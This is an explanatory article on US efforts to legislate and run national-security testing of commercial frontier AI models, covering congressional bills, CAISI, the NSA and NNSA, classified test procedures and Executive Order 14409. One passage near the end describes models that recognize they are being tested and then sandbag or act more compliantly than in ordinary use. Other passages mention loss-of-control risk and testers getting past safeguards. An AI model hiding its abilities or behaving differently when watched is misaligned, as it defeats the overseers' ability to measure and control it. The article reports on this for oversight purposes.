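# Legislating national-security testing of commercial frontier AI models in the United States

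## What is national-security testing of a commercial AI model, and why does it need a law?

In national-security testing of commercial AI, government agencies examine artificial intelligence models that private companies build and sell. The agencies want to know whether a model could help someone attack the United States or could escape the control of the people running it. They look mainly at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Congress is arguing over pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a developer releases a model to the public. As of December 2026, this testing rests on voluntary agreements with companies and on an executive order that asks for their cooperation. Several bills in Congress would require it by law.

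Federal law has no single definition of a frontier model, and each proposal sets its own criteria. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, defines one by ability, as a model that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, puts its main duties on large developers.

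A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it, for instance by training it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A tester without the weights can send the model questions and read its answers, but has less freedom to probe the model itself. A company that hands over the weights must trust someone else to guard its most valuable property.

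### What the testers look for

The danger that gets the most attention is help with cyberattacks, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them, followed by help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), the Obernolte–Trahan bill, includes both in its definition of "catastrophic risk" and sets the threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Another danger, loss of control, need not involve a human attacker: a model pursues a course of action that its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department test for loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront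 a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

National-security testing measures what a model can do, which is often more than an ordinary customer sees. Companies train their models to refuse requests for weapons advice, so a tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model can do. Developers therefore frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that deals with the companies. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. The announcement gave no findings, so it is evidence that the testing happens but not that it catches many problems.

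Some of the tests have to be secret. To test whether a model could help a hostile state past a hard step in designing a nuclear weapon, an official must ask about a step that really is hard and know the right answer in order to mark the response. Even without the marking sheet, which shows how to get past that step, the question reveals which step matters. Cyber tests raise the same problem when they draw on flaws that the government knows about and the software's maker does not. Results can be as sensitive as questions, because a finding that a certain model gives good advice on a certain weapon would show an attacker which model to use. Another reason to keep questions private is that published ones tend to end up in the training data for later models, which makes the scores much less informative.

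The main argument for having government do the testing is that a company can hire biologists and hackers but cannot, on its own authority, hold nuclear weapon design secrets or intelligence about foreign hacking. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the government's work. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Congress's nonpartisan research arm, the Congressional Research Service (CRS), notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Trahan has also complained about secrecy, saying that her bill would place responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it".

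### Four legal steps that debate runs together

"Government testing" can mean any of four arrangements, and they differ a great deal in what they demand of a company.

1. The law lets an agency test models from companies that are willing. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI work this way.
2. The law, or the president, directs an agency to offer tests, and companies remain free to decline. Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, told agencies to design such a voluntary framework within 60 days.
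3. The law obliges companies to let an agency examine a model. This is an access requirement, and Warner's bill contains one: developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access at least 21 days before release.
4. The law forbids release until an agency or a set process has cleared the model. This is an approval requirement, of the kind that keeps a new drug off the US market until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it.

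For a company, the biggest difference is between offering a model for testing and being required to submit it, as reflected in the title of the law firm King & Spalding's briefing on Warner's proposals, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. For the public, the difference between access and approval may matter more. If the law requires only access, a company that has handed over its model and waited out the required period may release it even if the testers found something alarming. The agency can issue a warning and look for another law under which to act. If the law requires approval, the company cannot release the model until the agency approves it. The agency can then block a release because of what the tests found, but staff shortages at the agency would also delay releases across the industry.

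Published accounts of the same bill can place it at different steps. Roll Call describes the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as requiring the Energy Department to set up a testing program, which sounds like a duty on the department alone. Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* describes it as requiring systems to meet specified safety criteria before deployment, which is approval. Briefly's summary is weak evidence for so large a claim, and neither description is a substitute for the bill's operative clauses, which set out who must do what, by when, and what happens if they do not.

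### What an agency can do without a statute, and what Congress adds

Much of this testing needs no new law. An agency with a general mission in the field can write tests, hire people to run them and sign agreements with any company that consents. A president can tell agencies to do all this, but an executive order is an instruction to officials. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes everything in it "subject to the availability of appropriations" and disclaims any authority to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

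Congress can add four things to the voluntary arrangement, most obviously duties on companies that would rather not take part. CRS notes that the arrangement leaves gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. A statute could close the first gap by making testing compulsory, but a badly drafted one could still cover too few models or allow too little time for review. Congress can also add penalties for companies that breach their duties. Warner's bill would fine violators at least $100,000 a day.

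Third, a law is more durable than an executive order, because a president can rescind an order alone, while repealing a statute takes another act of Congress. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an earlier order on AI, on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025. Hawley gave roughly this reason for his own bill. He told Roll Call that the administration was doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up so we know that it's going to be done going forward". Finally, a law can provide money. Executive Order 14409 relies on funds that agencies already have, and CRS found it unclear how they would pay for some of the new work.

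Older statutes on trade, emergencies and defense production already give the executive branch some power to compel AI companies to act. CRS mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. In September 2026 Trump posted that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" The extent of those powers is disputed. In a letter released on August 4 (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026), Warner and four other Democratic senators objected to how the administration was using its discretion, criticizing opaque standards for judging a model's risk and warning against relying on ad hoc, case-by-case regulation.

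House Speaker Mike Johnson disagrees, arguing that companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium on development would make the country lose its lead over China. A moratorium goes much further than any of the four steps, so his argument applies only weakly to an access requirement. A better objection to legislating is that several of the largest developers already submit models voluntarily. The case for a statute is that some developers may not, and that a later administration may lose interest in testing.

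### How the defense and intelligence bills move

Congress can pass an AI testing bill on its own or as part of a larger bill. Standalone bills have fared badly. In mid-September 2026, Roll Call found that there were several bipartisan AI safety bills but that none had a critical mass of support. This is why so much attention goes to two annual laws, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) and the Intelligence Authorization Act (IAA).

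The NDAA sets policy for the Defense Department and for the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the process begins in February with the president's budget request. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees hold hearings and then mark up separate bills, debating and voting on changes line by line. The House committee's full markup is public and lasts twelve to twenty hours, according to Thornberry (2021) in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*. The Senate committee usually works behind closed doors. On the floor, House members have sometimes been able to offer hundreds of amendments, many of which pass in batches, and the Senate has sometimes taken up more than a hundred.

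House custom normally requires a committee member whose amendment touches another committee's jurisdiction to bring a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to review it. Duties on commercial software companies are likely to touch other committees' jurisdiction, so a chair who opposes a testing mandate may be able to stop it at this stage, without a vote, by withholding the letter.

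Both chambers must then pass identical text. Traditionally, a conference committee with members from each chamber negotiates that text, and nobody can amend its report. Lately, committee leaders have often negotiated directly instead. For fiscal year 2026, they released an agreed text on December 8, 2025, drafted as an amendment to an unrelated Senate bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The House passed it two days later by 312 to 112, the Senate agreed on December 17 by 77 to 20, and the president signed it the next day. An agreed text released in December can omit a provision that won a committee vote in June or include one that neither chamber debated.

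The IAA serves a similar purpose for the intelligence agencies. The House and Senate intelligence committees write it, and it often becomes law as a division of the NDAA. The fiscal year 2025 IAA, for example, is division F of that year's NDAA. It contains the section on the NSA's AI Security Center, where Warner's bill would send frontier models.

Members attach other measures to the NDAA because it nearly always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee counts the fiscal 2027 bill as the 66th in an annual series. A senator whose proposal would never get its own floor time can hope to see it pass as part of the NDAA, and colleagues who dislike the proposal must decide whether to vote against the whole defense bill over it. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to use the NDAA to give AI companies a narrow exemption from competition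 law.

The fiscal 2027 bill has been a less reliable vehicle than usual. The House passed it on July 22 by only 216 to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran, and had arranged to attach a disputed voter-identification measure before sending it on (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked their own chamber's version the week before. By mid-October, the full House had passed its text, but only a committee had passed the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). On November 12, Democrats were pressing to strike a provision on technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

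Committees can also instruct agencies without legislating, through the reports that accompany their bills. These instructions are not legally binding, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on navigating the NDAA says that officials generally treat them as mandates. They can push an agency to offer tests but cannot require a private company to do anything.

### Authorizing a program and paying for it

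The NDAA is an authorization bill, though press reports, including the July headline, often wrongly call it a spending bill. An authorization creates a program or tells an agency to run it, and may name a sum that Congress thinks suitable. The agency can spend money only if a separate law appropriates it, so Congress can authorize a testing center without funding it.

Money for AI testing is spread across several spending bills. The yearly defense appropriations bill covers the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, so it would be the natural source of funds for work at the NSA. The same committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that nuclear weapons programs are funded in other bills, even though the NDAA authorizes them. NIST's budget, which includes CAISI's,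 comes through another. A law that told the NSA, the nuclear weapons programs and CAISI to test models together would therefore depend on three separate spending decisions every year. When Congress misses its deadlines, it usually passes a stopgap that continues the previous year's funding, and stopgaps generally do not let agencies start new programs. The military operated under a stopgap for all of fiscal year 2025.

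A bill also lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, and its supporters must then reintroduce it and start over. Warner and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced an earlier AI security bill in the U.S. Senate (2024) on May 1 of that year, and it lapsed when the 118th Congress ended. The present Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027. The U.S. Senate's official record of the 2026 bill, S. 5061, dates its introduction to July 21, 2026, which left less than six months to pass it.

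## Which agencies can test these models, and how does a classified test work?

The voluntary arrangement and the bills in Congress rely on the same three parts of the government. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, holds the testing agreements with companies. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, has an AI Security Center. The Energy Department owns the national laboratories, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains US nuclear weapons. CAISI has the broadest known record with commercial models but very little money. The NSA and the Energy Department have the classified information, secure facilities and far larger budgets, but the public knows less about any testing they do.

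### CAISI and its agreements with companies

CAISI exists by executive action. After Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed and restructured it in June 2025, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The office survived the order's repeal, so it evidently does not depend on the order. It operates under NIST's general mission of measurement research and the secretary's instructions, and a later secretary could probably shrink it without asking Congress.

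By October 2026 the administration had renamed the office again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The office's agreements with companies predate the new name.

CAISI cannot demand a model or delay a release, so its access depends on those agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The five agreements cover most of the leading American developers, though not Meta or Amazon. NIST said they provide for evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards, joint research, and the option of testing in classified environments. The announcement omitted details that would show how strong the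 access is, such as how many days the testers get and whether a company must wait for their results.

NIST's count of more than 40 completed evaluations may include both pre-release evaluations and post-release assessments, since it directly follows a sentence covering both. An evaluation could also be anything from a few days of automated questions to months of expert work.

CAISI's budget suggests that many of the evaluations were small. The office gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. If it had that budget throughout the 21 months between the first agreements and the May announcement, and spent all of it on 40 evaluations, the average cost would have been less than $450,000. The real average must be lower, because the office also writes guidance and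 does research.

CAISI makes up for some of this by borrowing evaluators from other agencies. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which dates from November 2024. Knowledge Hub Media lists its members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and the National Institutes of Health. Evaluators from these agencies can join CAISI's tests, so the tests can draw on secrets that CAISI does not hold if the agency holding them chooses to help.

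Some evidence suggests that the tests find real problems. Anthropic reports that testers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found several ways around its safeguards, both before and after release, and that its engineers used the findings to strengthen those safeguards. Anthropic is describing its own cooperation, and its account concerns safeguards, which are easier to discuss in public than weapons knowledge. The account is still more informative than a count of evaluations because it describes faults that engineers then fixed.

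### The 2026 limits on CAISI

The White House took much closer control of CAISI in 2026. In April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays this account from the news site The Information. That month, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out as CAISI's director after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since.

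The May agreements ran into trouble almost at once. CAISI's staff were told, without explanation, to take down the web page announcing them, and the White House and the Commerce Department would not comment on the record on whether the program was continuing, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The text survives in a bulletin NIST e-mailed to subscribers. An industry source described a dispute over whether testing belonged in the civilian Commerce Department or with the national-security agencies. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, took the second approach, giving classified cyber testing to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted that the order did not mention CAISI.

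A week later, on June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The sources expected CAISI to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials also thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

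The claim about an internal instruction comes from unnamed sources, which are weak evidence, but later events support it. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, sent a letter asking Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Budd, 2026). His main example was CAISI's work reporting significant security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Members of Congress were asking about the missing reports in August, and in November the Associated Press found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

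Some material on testing is public. On October 28 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test questions made through a partnership with CAISI to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On November 24 CAISI released a draft testing guide for public comment. Both concern how to test, whereas the June instruction reportedly covered CAISI's findings about particular models. Outsiders can therefore again criticize some of CAISI's methods, but they cannot see how a given model performed.

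In October, Reuters reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs.

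### The NSA's AI Security Center

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023, and Congress later wrote it into law in section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025. That section does not let the center require a company to hand over a model. The NSA's wider powers to collect intelligence are aimed at foreign targets and are poorly suited to examining an American company's unreleased product.

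The NSA's staff know about software flaws that the software's makers have not found, how foreign intelligence services break into networks, and which defenses tend to hold. They can use this knowledge to give a model a task that has no published solution and see how far it gets. A commercial testing firm can also build hard tasks, but it cannot tell whether a model has rediscovered a technique that a foreign government is using in secret. The NSA also has large classified computing facilities and many people cleared to work in them.

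The government keeps the NSA's budget and staff numbers secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many people at the center test models or how many models they could test in a month. The agency's record with commercial models is nearly as hard to judge. It belongs to the TRAINS Taskforce and has a leading part in the classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409, but these roles don't show how well it tests.

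CISA, its partner in those tests, defends civilian networks and has much closer ties to the companies that run power grids and hospitals. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's gutting of agencies and contradictory impulses on regulation undermine trust in its capacity to oversee AI risks. The Brennan Center often criticizes the administration, but the concern about capacity does not depend on the center's politics, because an order can give an agency a new task without providing the staff to do it.

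### The Energy Department and the nuclear weapons laboratories

The Energy Department has the strongest legal position of the three on nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts it in charge of Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of their explosive material. The government has long held that such information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so if a company's own testers got a correct weapon design out of its model, that answer might be secret. Congress created NNSA within the department through the fiscal 2000 NDAA, and the annual NDAA still sets much of the agency's policy.

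NNSA's specialists work mainly at Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, three laboratories run by contractors. The laboratories have weapon-design experience that no company can hire on the open market, and supercomputers that run classified simulations. NNSA's budget is above $20 billion a year, about two thousand times CAISI's, but nearly all of it goes to warheads, naval reactors and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, so the total is a poor guide to how much is available for testing AI. The supercomputers are also needed for other work, and a machine built to simulate explosions may need considerable preparation before it can run a commercial language model.

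NNSA has the best-documented record of classified work on a commercial model. It began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, four months before CAISI's predecessor announced its first agreements, and then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot program due to run until February 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The Energy Department, which includes NNSA, has less of an advantage outside nuclear weapons. Its laboratories also do biological and cyber research, but universities, companies and other agencies have expertise in those fields too.

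### The division of labor in the 2024 memorandum

In an October 2024 National Security Memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, President Biden tried to settle which agencies should test what by giving each the work that matched its expertise.

The Commerce Department became the main point of contact for AI developers and would arrange "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing". The AI Safety Institute had 180 days to pursue preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, according to Center for Health Security (2024). According to Lawfare, these tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and a system's ability to act on its own. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests for offensive cyber threats, according to a summary by the law firm DLA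 Piper (2024). The Energy Department and NNSA were responsible for testing for nuclear and radiological risks. They were to maintain the ability to run both classified and unclassified tests, including red teaming, in which experts try to make a system fail or misbehave. The R Street Institute notes that their task also included the secure transfer of models, without which a company would be unlikely to hand over its weights.

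A developer would thus have one office to contact, while the classified work stayed with agencies already equipped to protect it. The weakness is that someone has to combine the agencies' findings. A model might give only modest help with each step of an attack that spans two agencies' fields, and neither agency would see how much it helped overall. The TRAINS Taskforce, set up the following month, was one response to this problem.

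It is unclear whether the memorandum is still in effect. According to its opening lines, it fulfills a directive in Executive Order 14110, which Trump has since rescinded. Rescinding an order does not automatically cancel a separate directive issued under it. Three days after the rescission, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The public record does not establish how that review treated the memorandum, part of which is in a classified annex.

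In practice, parts of the arrangement have lasted. Lutnick designated CAISI as industry's main point of contact, a role it still held in May 2026, and NNSA kept working with Anthropic after the change of president. Classified cyber testing now proceeds under Executive Order 14409, which also involves the Treasury. Accounts of the 2024 plan don't give the Treasury such a role. The memorandum is best read as the origin of the present division of labor, and a company or agency would be unwise to rely on it as current authority.

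### How a classified test runs

NNSA's work with Anthropic shows most of the steps in a classified test, although some details are secret. No statute obliged Anthropic to take part, so the two sides first had to agree on what NNSA could examine and how each would protect its own information. NNSA needed to keep weapons knowledge classified, and Anthropic needed to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic says that reconciling these needs was harder than the technical work.

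The next choice is whether testers get the ordinary customer interface, a version with safeguards reduced, or the model's weights. Testers who have the weights can also study the model's internal workings and run it for as long as they like without the company watching.

Testers cannot type a classified question into a commercial website, because that would put the question on the company's computers. Instead, the company either delivers the model's weights to a government facility or installs the model on a cloud service approved for secret work, where testers can question it without holding a copy of the weights. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, according to Axios. Amazon runs separate data centers for classified government customers.

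The testers who question the model need security clearances and work in guarded rooms on a network cut off from the internet. This protects the questions but makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker could have the model search the web, run programs and use other tools. Testers have to rebuild any of these tools inside the closed network to measure what the model can do with them.

The questions can take several forms. In red teaming, experts hold open-ended conversations with the model and follow up on whatever looks promising. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, which allows fair comparison between models but becomes outdated quickly. An uplift study measures how much better people with the model do than people who have only ordinary sources, such as a search engine. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide from CAISI at NIST released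 in November, covers uplift studies and is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

Uplift is the closest measure of what officials want to know, because a model that recites textbook chemistry adds little danger if the textbook is in every library. But uplift is hard to measure. Suppose that 20 percent of people complete a task without the model and 30 percent complete it with the model. A study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Finding nearly 600 suitable people who have clearances and do not already know the answer would be very difficult. Classified tests therefore tend to rely on expert judgment, which is quicker but depends heavily on which experts are chosen.

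The scoring of a classified test is harder to check than that of an ordinary scientific test, which a rival laboratory could repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard for the classified cyber tests and to decide which models meet it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. Adding them would use up scarce time before a release, but that seems reasonable if it lets someone catch a mistake in a secret scoring scheme.

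Last, the agency decides what to tell the company. Most of a developer's engineers lack clearances, and a finding they cannot read will not help them fix anything. NNSA therefore wrote a list of risk indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's team, so the engineers learned what to look for without learning everything NNSA knew about why it mattered. For cyber tests under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers, as Budd notes.

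### The nuclear classifier and its error rates

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories, much as a spam filter sorts e-mail. It labels conversations with Claude that look like attempts to get help with nuclear weapons. The work began after NNSA staff had spent a year red teaming Claude models.

To test the classifier without using real customers' conversations, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated similar ones, some harmful and some benign. The set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. They then adjusted the classifier together and repeated the process.

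In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These are good results, but they rest on few benign prompts. Because there were no false alarms, the 3.8 percent of labels that were wrong were all missed harmful prompts. The classifier missed 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts, so harmful prompts must have been about 73 percent of the total (3.8 divided by 5.2). If the total was a little over 300, only about 80 were benign. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4 percent, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence.

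A classifier's false-alarm rate matters because real attempts to build a bomb are so rare. If 100 of a million conversations were real attempts, a classifier that caught about 95 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would flag about 95 real attempts and 10,000 innocent conversations. More than 99 percent of its flags would be wrong. A company can tolerate this if a flag only leads to a second check, but much less easily if it cuts off the customer.

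Something similar happened in practice, though Anthropic gives no numbers. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic concludes that the classifier works well outside the laboratory, which may be true, but the published evidence is a small synthetic test and a few anecdotes.

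The error rates also measure only the filter, not the model. Anthropic's account includes no findings from NNSA's year of red teaming, so readers cannot tell whether Claude could provide dangerous information about nuclear weapons. This is the main frustration of classified testing for a public that wants reassurance. It was less of an obstacle for Anthropic, because the company got a list it could use. Anthropic also offered to share its approach with other developers.

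### Where the tests fail

Time is the most obvious limit. NNSA and Anthropic spent a year on red teaming before they began to build the classifier. Executive Order 14409 asks companies for up to 30 days of access before release, down from a reported 90 in an earlier draft, and Warner's bill would require at least 21. Later tests may need less time than the first, because much of that year presumably went into arrangements that can be reused, and testers can ask a second model many of the same questions. Even so, testers may need part of a 30-day window to install the model on a secure network, and experts who find something worrying near the end will have little time to follow it up. A company may also keep training the model during the window and then release a slightly different version from the one the agency tested.

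Weak access can make a dangerous model look safe. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used poor prompts, the wrong tools or a version that refuses too readily. Test results therefore set only a lower limit on what the model can do. Better access helps testers find out why a model failed. With a version that does not refuse, they can rule out refusal as the cause, and with the weights, they can retrain the model on related tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. Testing through an ordinary interface is especially inadequate for a model whose weights will be public, since anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards that the testers saw.

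A harder problem is that a model may recognize that it is being tested. Models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and some now write in their reasoning that a task looks artificial. A model that recognizes a test may do worse than it could on dangerous tasks, which researchers call sandbagging, and the test would then miss an ability. It may also follow the rules more carefully than it would in ordinary use, which would undermine the tests for loss of control in particular.

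Classified testing is likely to make it easier for a model to recognize that it is being tested, because the closed network, the missing internet connection and the run of questions about weapons are clues that an ordinary customer's conversation would lack. Anthropic found real conversations "more complex and surprising" than its synthetic ones, and a model may be able to detect the same difference. Testers can read the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognized the test, but a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. Testers who have the model's weights can also look for signs of this recognition in its internal activity, or try to suppress the recognition and see whether the answers change. These methods are still imperfect, and testers who have only the ordinary interface cannot use them.

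## What does the present voluntary arrangement ask of companies?

Under Executive Order 14409, the government asks a company with a powerful new model to let officials measure how well the model can hack. If it hacks well enough, officials also ask to examine it for up to 30 days before the company shares it with outside partners. The company can refuse both requests. In the autumn of 2026, President Trump added a safety accord with six companies and a task force on AI risks, but neither requires companies to submit models for testing.

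### What counts as a covered frontier model

The order's testing provisions apply to a "covered frontier model", a term it does not define. In section 3, Trump instead told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmarking process, use it to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set the threshold at which a model becomes covered. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser and, through NIST, the Commerce Department.

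The NSA's director makes the final determination. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the director heads an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulatory body such as NIST. The order is somewhat unclear about whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model, though Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* describes the role as deciding which systems qualify. In either case, the order gives developers no way to appeal.

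Whether the order covers a model depends only on the model's hacking ability. A model that gave excellent help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, and any government testing of it would have to happen under other arrangements, such as CAISI's agreements. The order also sets no minimum size or cost for a model, so a small company's specialized hacking tool could qualify.

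A developer cannot tell on its own whether its model is covered, because the benchmark is secret. Section 3 therefore lets developers ask the government about models still "under development". By asking, a company gives officials information about a product it may not have announced.

### The 30-day window

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered a week of access to a covered model would still be within the order's terms. In the text published in the Federal Register, the window comes before release to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. Many accounts suggest that the window ends later, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), which places it before release to the public.

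If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and utilities on June 1 and to the public on July 15, the government's window would close on June 1. Officials could keep testing during the 44 days before public release only if the developer left their access open. The order does not specify when the window ends for a company that skips the partner stage, although public release would be the natural date.

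The developer and the government would choose the trusted partners together, so the government would have some say over a company's first customers, though the order gives it no veto. A hospital or bank that gets a strong hacking model before attackers do can use it to find and fix its own weaknesses. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models where appropriate.

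A company that takes part has to trust the government with its secrets. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract hackers, and that companies may face more probing questions about how they designed and trained a model. The order calls for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and safeguards against untrustworthy insiders, but it gives companies no right that they could enforce against the government in court. If an official leaked a developer's secrets, the developer would have to rely on a signed agreement or another law. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes such leaks a crime but does not itself let the company sue.

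### If a company declines or releases early

The order contains no penalty for a company that declines to take part. A developer can also start the process, then withdraw and release the model on the fifth day. The order does not make releasing a model an offense. Its only criminal provision directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The language ruling out mandatory licensing applies only to section 3. Officials cannot cite that section as their authority for a licensing requirement, but section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws.

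The government's other powers give a company reason to hesitate before declining a test. In June, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the administration effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by putting them under export controls. It let them return after Anthropic had worked with officials on security. Separately, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of that action. Neither case is known to have been a punishment for refusing a test. But both show how much the government can do to a company it is in dispute with, so developers may feel less free to decline than the word "voluntary" in the order suggests. Fear probably does not fully explain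 why companies cooperate, since Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to government testing in 2024, long before these events.

A company that signed up and then released a model early might be breaking a promise to the government. Outsiders cannot tell, because the detailed terms are confidential.

### The confidential framework of August 2026

Officials had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, and on August 4 they went over it with company staff in Washington. Forlini's sources said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended. Mitchell adds Google (*SCOOP*, Daily Signal, 2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and only participating companies would see the details, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026).

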